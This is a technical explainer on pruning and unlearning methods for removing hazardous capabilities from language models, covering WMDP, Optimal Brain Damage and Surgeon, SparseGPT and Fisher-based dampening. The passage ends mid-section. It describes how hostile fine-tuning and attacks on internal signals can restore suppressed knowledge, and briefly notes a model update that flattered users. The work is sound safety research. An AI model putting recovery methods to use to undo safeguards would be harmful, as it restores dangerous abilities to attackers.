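# Removing hazardous capabilities from a language model by saliency-based pruning, and whether they can be recovered

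## What pruning does and what counts as removing a capability

Saliency-based pruning edits a trained neural network by setting some of its weights, the numbers stored in the network, to zero. To choose which ones, an engineer estimates each weight's saliency, which is how much the network's errors would grow if that weight were zero. Optimal Brain Damage, a 1989 paper, used a score of this kind to shrink networks by deleting the parts that mattered least. Researchers have since used saliency to find and delete the parts of a language model that matter a great deal for one dangerous ability and little for anything else.

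### Weights, loss and deletion

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are often billions of numbers adjusted during training. The basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the output of the layers before it as its input.

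Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, in which two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, while feed-forward layers process each position separately. A feed-forward layer computes

f(z) = W_out · σ(W_in · z + b_in) + b_out

where z is the layer's input, W_in holds the weights leading into its neurons, W_out holds the weights leading out, σ is the simple function, and the two b terms are constants called biases.

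Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, averaged over a body of text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. A training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning continues this procedure after the main training, on a smaller and more specialised body of text.

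Pruning needs no training steps and can act on single weights or whole units. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) delete a feed-forward neuron by setting its input weights, input bias and output weights to zero, so that nothing passes through it.

A neuron with two inputs is enough to show the effect. Suppose its weights are 0.8 and 0.5, and its output is just the weighted sum of its inputs, without the simple function. The loss is the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. An everyday example has inputs 1 and 0.1 and the correct answer 0.85. An example of the unwanted ability has inputs 0 and 2 and the correct answer 1.

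| | Everyday example | Unwanted ability |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights intact | output 0.85, loss 0 | output 1, loss 0 |
| Second weight set to zero | output 0.80, loss 0.0025 | output 0, loss 1 |
| First weight set to zero | output 0.05, loss 0.64 | output 1, loss 0 |

Pruning should delete the second weight, because removing it destroys the unwanted ability and barely affects the everyday one, while removing the first would do the reverse. Nobody can test every combination of deletions in a real model, so the method relies on estimates. Abilities in a real model are also not neatly divided between separate weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes facts as entangled across shared weights, so an edit aimed at one can disturb others.

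### Hazardous capabilities and how researchers measure them

Developers usually use "hazardous capability" to mean the ability to give someone real help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes dangerous abilities that arise from combining pieces of knowledge that are each useful on their own. These abilities are much harder to trace to particular training texts than individual facts are.

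Researchers mostly measure knowledge, however. The common benchmark is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released in *The WMDP Benchmark*. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, counts 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

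WMDP measures hazardous knowledge by proxy. Publishing questions about the most dangerous material would help attackers, so experts wrote questions about its precursors, neighbouring topics and components instead. The question writers also took out 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive, and used them as a private check. Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, scored much the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after an attempt to remove the knowledge. This is decent evidence that the proxy tracks hazardous knowledge in biology, though it comes from one model.

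Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to turn its knowledge into a weapon. They argue that a low score probably means the model lacks the knowledge needed to help. The second inference is weaker because it assumes that a model's answers reveal everything its weights contain.

It is easy to lower a model's WMDP score by damaging the whole model, so researchers also report a second score, usually on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, as it does on WMDP. Li and colleagues tried several removal methods on Zephyr-7B, including their own, RMU, which uses fine-tuning to disrupt the model's internal signals on hazardous text. RMU cut the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, removing about five-sixths of the margin over guessing, while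 MMLU fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. LLMU, an earlier method, lowered the MMLU score more than the biology score, leaving them at 44.7% and 59.5%.

RMU preserved accuracy on college biology but greatly reduced it on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the targets. Losses in so few subjects barely change the average over all 57. Researchers call such losses collateral damage, and they use "separability" to mean how far one ability can fall before others fall with it.

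Any such edit starts from two bodies of text: a forget set, with examples of the capability to be removed, and a retain set, with examples of what the model must keep. The forget loss and retain loss are the model's average losses on these sets, and the developer wants to raise the forget loss without changing the retain loss. The terms "forget set" and "retain set" come from privacy research, where the forget set is an actual part of the training data, such as one person's records. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the ideal result in that setting is a model retrained from scratch on the rest of the data. Retraining a large language model this way is generally too expensive, so researchers are interested in unlearning, which covers any change to a trained model meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities without starting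 again.

For capabilities, researchers have to choose samples for the two sets, and their choice affects the result. For WMDP's biology questions, Li and colleagues used biology papers as the forget set and general encyclopedia text as the retain set. They left the test questions out of the forget set because they wanted a method that could generalise from limited examples. They attribute the virology losses partly to the retain set, since encyclopedia text gives little information about where ordinary virology ends and weapons-related virology begins. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

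### Three meanings of "removed"

A developer who reports removing a capability may mean that the model no longer shows it, that the weights no longer contain it, or that it would be hard to restore by retraining. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

The behavioural claim is that the model no longer shows the ability when someone asks for it. Benchmarks such as WMDP test this directly, but their scores depend on how the questions are asked, and researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned information by changing the question format. Shankar and colleagues describe an attack on an unlearned model's internal signals that raised its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Because the attack did not change the weights, they must still have contained the knowledge after unlearning.

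A stronger claim is that the information has gone from the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define this with a counterfactual. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that it had dated from 1949, and that the model had learned that year instead. If unlearning has truly removed the fact, the edited weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols, with θ for the original weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the correct answer, the condition is

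I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge. The pruned neuron in the example above meets it: had the second weight been 0.7 instead of 0.5, the neuron after pruning would look exactly the same.

That neuron is still very easy to reteach. One training step of suitable size on the unwanted example moves the second weight from zero back to 0.5. A neuron that had started with a zero there would need the same single step, so pruning has done all one could ask by comparison with an untaught neuron, even though the ability is still easy to acquire. In the remaining sense of "removed", which is based on this comparison, the edited model needs as much training to learn the ability as a model that never had it.

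*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that behaves as if it lacks a capability has really lost it. The team trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A randomly initialised model trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean at about the same pace as the English-only model. The faster relearning therefore came from something left in the original weights that the outputs did not reveal.

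A model's lack of information about a task does not determine how much training it needs to learn that task. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) constructed pairs of tiny models that give the same outputs and contain no information about the task. One model in each pair learns the task in a single training step, while the other makes no progress under the same training. The number of training steps needed depends on how the weights respond to training as well as on what they contain. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that the information has been removed.

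Deeb and Roger also object that relearning time lacks a reliable baseline. The number of steps a model needs to regain an ability does not, by itself, show whether the knowledge was hidden or learned afresh. A model that never had the ability would supply the baseline, but for a large model that means a second full training run. Some groups have trained such models at moderate scale by filtering the relevant text out of the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a model of 1.8 billion weights treated with RMU needed one-thirteenth as much text to regain its ability as a model trained without the relevant words needed to learn it.

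### Hosted and open-weight models

The importance of whether a removed capability can be retrained depends on who holds the weights. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send text in and get text back. Users who cannot retrain the model cannot recover the capability that way. The developer must still keep the capability out of reach of hostile prompts, which is hard, but can also filter requests and replies or withdraw a model that proves dangerous. Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, but Li and colleagues argue that the company can repeat the unlearning after the customer's training and before the model goes into service. They therefore left later fine-tuning out of RMU's threat model, and wrote that their work did not address relearning in openly released models.

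Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why the developer's usual tools fail for such models. Users can switch off any external filter, retrain the model as they like and pass copies on. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, a hosted model, after an update turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month.

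For these models, the relevant property is tamper resistance, which *DETER* (2026) defines as the difficulty of recovering a suppressed ability by fine-tuning. Unlearning applied after training often does poorly by this standard, because the ability returns after relatively little further training. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make recovery laborious.

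How hard it is to recover a capability depends on what the attacker lacks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments). Several thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little, but good training text on a dangerous subject may be hard to find. An attacker with plenty of such text is limited only by the cost of training, but one without it has to rely on whatever the weights still contain, so it matters a great deal to that attacker whether the information is gone or only hidden.

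Pruning is an attractive way to remove a hazardous capability because setting a weight to zero erases its old value. Its usefulness depends on whether it can remove a narrow capability without damaging the rest of the model, given how much different abilities share the same weights. It also depends on whether the capability stays gone when someone else obtains the model and trains it further.

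## Scoring weights with Optimal Brain Damage

The simplest way to choose which weights to delete is to pick the smallest in magnitude. Setting a weight of 0.01 to zero usually changes a network's output less than setting a weight of 2 to zero, and engineers in the 1980s had some success with this rule. But deleting a small weight can change the output a lot if the weight multiplies a large input or feeds a sensitive part of the network. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla proposed ranking weights by saliency instead. They worked on reading handwritten digits at AT&T Bell Laboratories and wanted smaller networks because a network with too many weights for its training data tends to do worse on new examples.

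Le Cun and colleagues predicted a weight's saliency, the damage caused by deleting it, from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Measuring saliency directly would mean deleting each weight on its own and running the network over the training data each time. For a language model with seven billion weights this would take seven billion runs, and it would not show the effect of deleting several weights together.

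### From the loss to a score

The prediction starts from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a known point using its derivatives at that point. If each weight w_i changes by an amount δ_i, the loss L changes by

ΔL = Σ g_i δ_i + ½ Σ h_ii δ_i² + ½ Σ h_ij δ_i δ_j + higher-order terms

where the third sum runs over all pairs of different weights. Here g_i is the gradient, or slope, for weight i. The h terms are second derivatives, which describe how fast the slopes themselves change. Together they form the Hessian, a table with one row and one column for every weight. An entry on its diagonal, h_ii, describes how sharply the loss curves when weight i moves alone. An off-diagonal entry, h_ij, describes how moving weight i alters the slope for weight j.

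Le Cun and colleagues' network had about 2,600 adjustable weights, so its Hessian had about 6.5 million entries and was very hard to compute. They made three approximations so that they wouldn't need the full matrix.

The "extremal" approximation drops the gradient term. It assumes that training has finished at a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss, so every slope is zero. At such a point the diagonal entries cannot be negative, so no deletion can appear to improve the network. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) makes the same assumption for large language models, on the grounds that their training has converged. The assumption concerns the loss that training minimised, so the slopes may be far from zero when the loss is measured on text chosen to represent a single capability.

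The "diagonal" approximation drops every off-diagonal term of the Hessian, so the predicted damage from deleting several weights is the sum of the damage from deleting each one alone. This prediction is wrong whenever two weights have overlapping functions or depend on each other.

The "quadratic" approximation drops the higher-order terms, which amounts to assuming that the loss has the same curvature everywhere. This assumption can be inaccurate for deletion, because deleting a weight moves it all the way to zero, however large it was.

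Only the sum of ½ h_ii δ_i² remains. Deleting weight k means changing it by −w_k, so its saliency is

s_k = ½ h_kk w_k²

A weight of 0.1 with a second derivative of 100 has a saliency of 0.5, while a weight of 2 with a second derivative of 0.05 has a saliency of 0.1. Deleting the smaller weight is therefore estimated to increase the loss five times as much. Ranking by size is guaranteed to give the same order as ranking by saliency only if the second derivative is the same for every weight.

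We can check the saliency formula on the neuron with weights 0.8 and 0.5, used earlier to illustrate deletion. With a squared-error loss, the second derivative for each weight is twice the square of its input. On the everyday example, with inputs 1 and 0.1, the second derivatives are 2 and 0.02, and the saliencies are 0.64 and 0.0025. These equal the actual losses from deleting each weight alone, because the loss is quadratic and its slope is zero. Deleting both weights raises the loss to 0.7225, which is 0.08 more than the sum of the two saliencies, because the saliencies leave out the off-diagonal term.

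### Computing the second derivatives cheaply

Training software computes gradients by back-propagation. It runs the network forward on an example, then works backwards from the output, using the slopes at each layer to find the slopes at the layer before. Le Cun and colleagues used a similar backward pass for the second derivatives. Let a_i be the weighted sum entering neuron i, z_j the output of neuron j, and w_ij the weight connecting j to i. Then

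∂²L/∂w_ij² = (∂²L/∂a_i²) · z_j²

so the pass needs only one curvature value per neuron to cover all the weights leading into it. It finds that value from the neurons in the next layer, labelled k:

∂²L/∂a_i² ≈ σ′(a_i)² Σ w_ki² (∂²L/∂a_k²) + σ″(a_i) Σ w_ki (∂L/∂a_k)

where σ′ and σ″ are the first and second derivatives of the neuron's simple function. The pass visits each connection once, as the gradient calculation does, so the two cost about the same. The engineer then averages the results over the training examples. Leaving out the term with σ″ guarantees that no estimate is negative.

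The second formula is approximate because it omits the curvature between pairs of neurons in the next layer. *Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Farrahi and colleagues, 2024) explains that including these pairs makes the computation grow with the square of the layer's width, and that the 1989 rule saves time by ignoring them. The diagonal approximation is therefore used twice, in the score and in the second derivatives used to calculate it. *Estimating the Hessian by Back-propagating Curvature* (2012) notes that the resulting estimates are biased unless the ignored terms are zero. Elsayed and colleagues made them much more accurate by starting the backward pass from exact values at the output layer, though they tested this on a network with only three hidden layers of 32 neurons.

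### The recipe and the 1989 experiment

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a suitable network design.
2. Train the network until it performs reasonably well.
3. Compute the second derivative for each weight.
4. Compute each weight's saliency.
5. Rank the weights and delete some with the lowest saliency.
6. Return to step 2.

A deleted weight stays frozen at zero during later training. Retraining is part of the method because the last step returns to training after each round of deletion.

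Le Cun and colleagues tried this on a network that read digits from zip codes on US mail. It had about 100,000 connections, but many shared a value, leaving 2,578 free parameters. *Optimal Brain Damage* describes the data as roughly 9,300 training examples and 3,350 test examples. A companion paper by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, gives 9,840 and 2,707. The companion paper also lists 9,298 handwritten and 3,349 printed digits in total, so *Optimal Brain Damage* may have reported those counts as the sizes of the training and test sets. The difference matters little for the pruning results.

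Le Cun and colleagues first deleted parameters without retraining. Deleting them in order of saliency raised the loss much less than deleting them in order of size, and random deletion raised it so much that the curve would not fit on the same graph. The sum of the saliencies predicted the actual loss well for up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that, the actual loss rose faster than predicted. They attribute the gap to off-diagonal terms, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to higher-order terms, which matter more once larger weights are deleted.

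With retraining, however, the loss on both the training and test sets stayed almost the same until about 1,500 parameters, around 60%, were deleted. This was an excellent result for compression, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a deletion to last, because it shows that a damaged network can recover its function through training. The deleted parameters stayed at zero during retraining, so the remaining ones must have compensated for them.

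Conditions in this experiment favoured recovery, because the deleted parameters were the least important ones and the team retrained the network on all its original data. A developer removing a hazardous capability deletes the weights most important to that capability, and someone trying to recover it may not have the original data. The 1989 result shows that a network can compensate for missing weights, but it gives little indication of how hard recovery would be under those conditions.

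The team also used saliency charts to prune an older version of the digit reader, which had 10,000 parameters. They removed the entire second-to-last layer, halving the number of parameters. The training loss rose tenfold and the test loss rose by 50%, but the network misclassified fewer test digits than before. A higher loss on hazardous text is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a model can no longer answer questions about it.

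### Optimal Brain Surgeon

In 1992 Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, removed the diagonal approximation and kept the other two. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole Hessian and adjusts the surviving weights at the moment of deletion. It looks for the change δ to all the weights that adds least to the loss, ½ δᵀHδ, on condition that weight q ends at zero. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for minimising under a constraint, gives a saliency and an adjustment:

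s_q = w_q² / (2 (H⁻¹)_qq)

δ = −(w_q / (H⁻¹)_qq) · H⁻¹e_q

H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, (H⁻¹)_qq is its qth diagonal entry, and H⁻¹e_q is its qth column. If the Hessian is diagonal, the first formula reduces to the Optimal Brain Damage score and the second leaves every other weight unchanged.

A neuron whose two inputs almost always rise and fall together might have two weights equal to 1 and a Hessian with 1 in both diagonal positions and 0.9 in the other two. Optimal Brain Damage ignores the 0.9 and gives each weight a saliency of ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon uses the inverse Hessian, which has 1/0.19, or about 5.26, on its diagonal and −0.9/0.19, or about −4.74, off it. This gives each weight a saliency of 1/(2 × 5.26), or about 0.095. When Optimal Brain Surgeon sets the first weight to zero, it also raises the second by 4.74/5.26 = 0.9, from 1 to 1.9. This change can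 largely compensate for removing the first weight because the two inputs carry most of the same information.

Ordinary training leads to the same result. After a plain deletion, the loss is 0.5 and its slope for the surviving weight is −0.9. One training step with a step size of 1 moves that weight to 1.9 and lowers the loss to 0.095, which undoes 81% of the damage while the deleted weight stays at zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon computes this adjustment without retraining. That is useful for compression, but anyone trying to remove a capability would want to prevent the surviving weights from compensating for the deletion.

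Deleting both weights raises the loss by 1.9, almost twice the 1.0 predicted by adding their separate scores of 0.5. If the off-diagonal entries were −0.9 instead, deleting both would raise it by only 0.1. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes the same two errors in a simpler score based on the gradient alone. Weights with small individual scores can have a large joint effect, and weights with large scores can be partly redundant. Any method that scores weights one at a time and adds up the results can make both errors.

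Hassibi and Stork found strongly non-diagonal Hessians in every problem they examined. One was a nine-weight network trained on exclusive-or, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Deletion by size, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each removed a different weight. The network still solved the problem perfectly after Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted one weight and adjusted the rest, but after either of the other deletions, no amount of further gradient descent brought the error to zero. So retraining does not always repair a deletion, at least in a network this small, where the eight remaining weights leave few other ways to compute the function.

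*Optimal Brain Surgeon*, a 1993 follow-up by Hassibi, Stork and colleagues, compared its method with Optimal Brain Damage on larger but still tiny networks. On a classifier with 64 weights, Optimal Brain Surgeon steadily lowered the test error until it had deleted 22 of them. With Optimal Brain Damage, which retrained after each deletion, the test error tended to rise. The team suspected that retraining was fitting the network to noise in the training data again. After the 24th deletion, Optimal Brain Surgeon also began to do badly on the training data, possibly because the quadratic approximation no longer held. On a network that controlled a photocopier, cutting the weights from 65 to 34 took the voltage error from 0.0124 to 0.012 with Optimal Brain Surgeon and to 0.023 with Optimal Brain Damage.

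The size of the full Hessian limited the method to networks of this sort. Storing it takes about n²/2 numbers for n weights, or more than 10¹⁹ for a model with seven billion weights. Hassibi and colleagues tried keeping only five directions of the inverse Hessian, but this left about twice as many weights or more in place, compared with the full method, on each of three benchmark problems. Even the diagonal is hard to compute at modern scale. *Hidden in Plain Sight* calls direct estimation of Hessian information for billions of weights computationally prohibitive, and substitutes a quantity that takes less computation and is tied to the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights during training.

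### SparseGPT and the layer Hessian

Second-order pruning became practical for large language models once researchers gave each layer a simpler target. Let W be a layer's table of weights and X the inputs that reach the layer while the model reads some sample text, known as calibration data. The aim is to find pruned weights Ŵ that keep the layer's output close to what it was, by minimising

‖WX − ŴX‖²

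which is the total squared change in the output. Frantar, Singh and Alistarh (2022), in *Optimal Brain Compression*, point out that this error is exactly quadratic and starts from a minimum of zero. The Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas, which are approximate for the model's loss, are therefore exact here. Each row of W produces its own output, so weights in different rows do not interact, and every row has the same Hessian, 2XXᵀ. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the shared table has about 17 million entries, whereas a Hessian over all the layer's weights would have about 280 trillion.

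Once rows have lost different weights, they can no longer share an inverse, so each needs its own. Frantar and colleagues found an exact way to update these inverses and used it to prune ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, in a little over an hour on one graphics processor. For a transformer, though, the method's running time grows with the fourth power of the layer width.

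*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) cuts this to the third power. It works through the columns of W from left to right, and when it deletes a weight, it adjusts only the weights to the right in the same row. All rows can therefore share one sequence of inverses, computed once. The method chooses deletions in blocks of 128 columns, using the Optimal Brain Surgeon score and taking earlier adjustments into account. Pruning a model with 175 billion weights took about four hours on a single processor. In tests on a 2.7-billion-weight model, the shortcut left layer errors about 20% larger on average than exact adjustment did.

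Frantar and Alistarh measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better. Deleting half the weights of OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, with SparseGPT changed its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.35 to 8.21, though perplexity did not improve on their two other test sets. Deleting half by size instead raised it above 40,000. The smallest model in the same family, with 125 million weights, went from 27.66 to 36.85 under SparseGPT. None of these models was retrained, so SparseGPT's adjustments alone kept the largest one working. Unlike the exclusive-or network, large models evidently have plenty of spare capacity, which is a reason to expect that retraining can compensate for deleted weights.

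The near-lossless result does not extend to every model. Su and Wang (2026), in *ROSE*, report that deleting 60% of the weights of LLaMA3-8B with SparseGPT raised its perplexity from 6.14 to 15.23. They attribute some of SparseGPT's error to pruning columns in a fixed order, which leaves few weights to compensate for deletions in the last columns. Most of their results improved when they pruned the columns with the largest expected errors first.

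The layer Hessian measures something narrower than the Hessian of the loss. The product XXᵀ describes how strong each of the layer's inputs is on the calibration text and how the inputs vary together, but it contains no information about the correct next word. SparseGPT also uses no gradient from the model's final output, so its score estimates how much a deletion disturbs one layer, whether or not the disturbance affects the model's predictions. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) finds that later layers can absorb errors from earlier ones, and notes that the usual error measure also depends on the scale of a layer's output. According to *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024), reducing the layer error can also overfit the calibration text, so that a pruned model with a smaller error on that text does worse elsewhere.

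*MOONSHOT* (Afriat, Meng and colleagues, 2026) ran several pruning methods with two targets, the layer error and an estimate of the training loss. Neither target was consistently better, and combining them usually beat using either alone. On Llama-3.2-1B with half its weights deleted, SparseGPT did better with the layer error, reaching a perplexity of 27.15 against 29.14 with the training loss. Wanda, a simpler method that by default multiplies a weight's size by the strength of its input, did better with the training loss, at 30.48 against 35.71. The training loss may have done poorly in some tests partly because its Hessian was estimated crudely, by averaging products of gradients over the calibration examples, which for these language models were 128 text samples.

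The choice of calibration text also matters, because for a given model the layer Hessian depends only on that text. SparseGPT uses 128 passages of general web text, each 2,048 tokens long, which suits a method meant to preserve general ability. If the calibration text were about a hazardous subject instead, the highest scores would go to weights that carry strong signals on that text, including many that the model needs for ordinary grammar and vocabulary.

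## Adapting the score to one capability

Optimal Brain Damage ranks weights by their effect on one loss. A developer who wants to remove a capability has to consider two, the forget loss and the retain loss. The Taylor expansion from 1989 applies to each separately. If weight i is deleted, the predicted changes are

ΔF_i ≈ −g^F_i w_i + ½ h^F_ii w_i²

ΔR_i ≈ −g^R_i w_i + ½ h^R_ii w_i²

where F marks the forget loss, R marks the retain loss, and g and h are the gradient and second derivative as before. Deleting several weights together adds a cross term to each prediction: ½ h_ij w_i w_j, summed over all pairs of different deleted weights.

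For instance, the second weight of the earlier neuron is 0.5. On the unwanted example, its gradient is zero and its second derivative is 8, so deleting it should raise the forget loss by 1. As with the everyday example, this prediction is exact because the gradient is zero, the loss is quadratic and only one weight is deleted. None of these conditions is likely to hold when a developer deletes many weights from a language model to remove a hazardous capability.

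### The 1989 approximations in targeted use

Le Cun and colleagues could drop the gradient term because they used the whole training loss, whose gradient is zero once training has converged. The gradients on different parts of the training text need not be zero, as long as they cancel out. If the forget text makes up 1% of the training data, its average gradient must be 99 times as large as the average gradient on the rest, and point the opposite way. Dropping the gradient term is therefore riskier for the forget loss than for the loss on the rest.

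The approximation is safer for the retain loss, though not always safe. *WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) finds that retain gradients are small when the retain set resembles the training data, and gives unlearning the Harry Potter books as a case where the retain set does not.

Changing the correct answer on the neuron's unwanted example shows how much the gradient term can matter. The neuron still outputs 1, so it is now slightly wrong in the first and third rows:

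| Correct answer | Gradient term | Curvature term | Actual change in forget loss after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +0.4 | +1 | +1.4 |
| 1.0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | +1 | +0.6 |

Curvature alone gives the same score in all three cases, although the damage in the first is more than twice that in the third.

The quadratic approximation also becomes less reliable. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the 1989 score to unlearning, bounds the neglected remainder by a constant times the cube of the size of the change. The 1989 predictions were accurate only for the lowest-scoring parameters, whereas capability removal starts with the highest-scoring ones.

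The shape of a language model's loss adds another problem. Suppose a single weight w sets the probability of the correct answer to 1/(1 + e^(−w)), so that deleting it leaves the model choosing between two answers at random. Using both the gradient and the curvature, the expansion gives:

| | Half-learned fact (w = 1) | Well-learned fact (w = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer before deletion | 0.73 | 0.998 |
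| Predicted rise in loss | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Actual rise in loss | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The prediction is good for the half-learned fact but almost twelve times too small for the well-learned one, so the two weights are ranked in the wrong order. When a model is nearly certain of a fact, small changes to the weight barely affect the loss. The slope and curvature are therefore both close to zero, and a score calculated at that point can miss the facts the model has learned best.

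The diagonal approximation ignores the cross terms, so it can lead a developer to delete weights to no effect. If the loss is ½(w₁ − w₂)² and both weights are 1, each weight has a saliency of 0.5, and deleting either one alone raises the loss by 0.5. Adding the saliencies predicts that deleting both will raise the loss by 1, but the loss stays at zero because the two weights are still equal. In compression, this mistake only means keeping two weights that could have been deleted, but in capability removal, both weights would rank high and deleting them would achieve nothing.

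The opposite error occurs when one part of a model can do the job of another, so that each looks unimportant while the other is intact. Pochinkov and Schoots recalculate their scores after each round of pruning partly for this reason, and report slightly better results than from pruning in one step. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, by Si, Li and colleagues (2026), reports a much larger difference from deleting weights linked to unsafe replies in Mistral-7B, an open model. Deleting 3% of the weights in one pass cut unsafe replies from 22.8% to 11.2%, but lowered the model's score for general usefulness from 8.07 to 2.70. Pruning in rounds, recalculating the scores each time, cut unsafe replies to 1.67% and left usefulness at 6.96. The single pass also spread its deletions evenly over the model, while the rounds concentrated on the highest-scoring components, so cross terms may explain only part of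 the gap.

### Fisher information and Selective Synaptic Dampening

Most practical scores avoid second derivatives altogether. A common substitute is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which needs only gradients:

F_i = average over examples of (∂L/∂w_i)²

An engineer runs the model forwards and backwards on each example, squares each weight's gradient, and averages the squares across examples. This takes about as much compute as a training pass over the same examples and requires storing one number per weight. Squaring before averaging prevents gradients with opposite signs on different examples from cancelling.

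The substitution has a theoretical basis, because the average squared gradient would equal the average second derivative if the answers were sampled from the model's own predicted probabilities. In practice, engineers usually take the answers from the data, which gives the empirical Fisher. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) sets out this version. With answers from the data, the squared gradient and the second derivative can differ a lot when the model is confident and correct. For the well-learned fact above, the second derivative is about 0.0025 and the squared gradient about 0.000006, some 400 times smaller. For the half-learned fact, the squared gradient is less than three times smaller. The empirical Fisher therefore underrates well-learned knowledge even more than the true curvature does.

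Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, use Fisher values to find weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the training data as a whole. They begin with a crude pruning rule that deletes every weight with a Fisher value above zero on the forget set. This would ruin the model, since most weights probably meet that condition. Their final rule selects weight i only if

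F_i(forget) > α · F_i(all data)

and then multiplies it by

β = min(λ · F_i(all data) / F_i(forget), 1)

The constant α controls how strict the selection is, and λ controls how far the selected weights shrink. Foster and colleagues preferred shrinking to deletion because deletion treats a weight just above the cut-off the same as one far above it. In most of their tests on ResNet18, an image classifier with 11 million weights, they set α to 10 and λ to 1. A weight whose Fisher value is nine times as high on the forget set then stays as it is, and one whose value is twenty times as high shrinks to a twentieth of its size. Every selected weight loses at least 90% of its value, so the method is close to pruning. With their settings for a face-recognition task, each selected weight loses at least 99.8%.

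Selective Synaptic Dampening does not use a weight's size in its selection rule. The size would cancel anyway, because dividing the Optimal Brain Damage score for the forget set by the score for all data leaves only the ratio of the two curvatures. The method is thus a relative form of this 1989 score, with Fisher values in place of second derivatives. The ratio can be high even for a weight that has little effect on either loss, and shrinking such a weight achieves very little.

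Comparing against all the training data is a shortcut, because an engineer can compute those Fisher values once, store them and discard the data. However, the values are averages that include the forget examples. If those examples make up a tenth of the data, no weight can score more than ten times as high on the forget set as on all the data, and an α of 10 selects nothing. A language model developer would probably need to use a sample of retain text instead, because running the model over its entire training set again would take too much compute.

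Foster and colleagues report good results on image classifiers. When they removed the class "rocket" from a ResNet18 trained on 100 kinds of image, accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%. The method changed 1.7% of the weights and took about two minutes, compared with 30 minutes for retraining from scratch. Results were less stable when they removed 100 random images, with accuracy on the remaining data varying by several percentage points between runs. Weapons-related virology has much less clear boundaries than an image class, so these tests provide little evidence of how cleanly the method would separate it from ordinary biology.

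### SNIP and the sign of the score

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, use the gradient and leave out curvature. Besides the familiar problems with the Hessian, they had another reason: they wanted to prune networks before training, when there is no minimum to expand around. Their derivation gives each weight a switch, c_i, which is 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is gone. The effect of turning the switch down slightly then stands in for the effect of turning it off:

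∂L/∂c_i = w_i · ∂L/∂w_i

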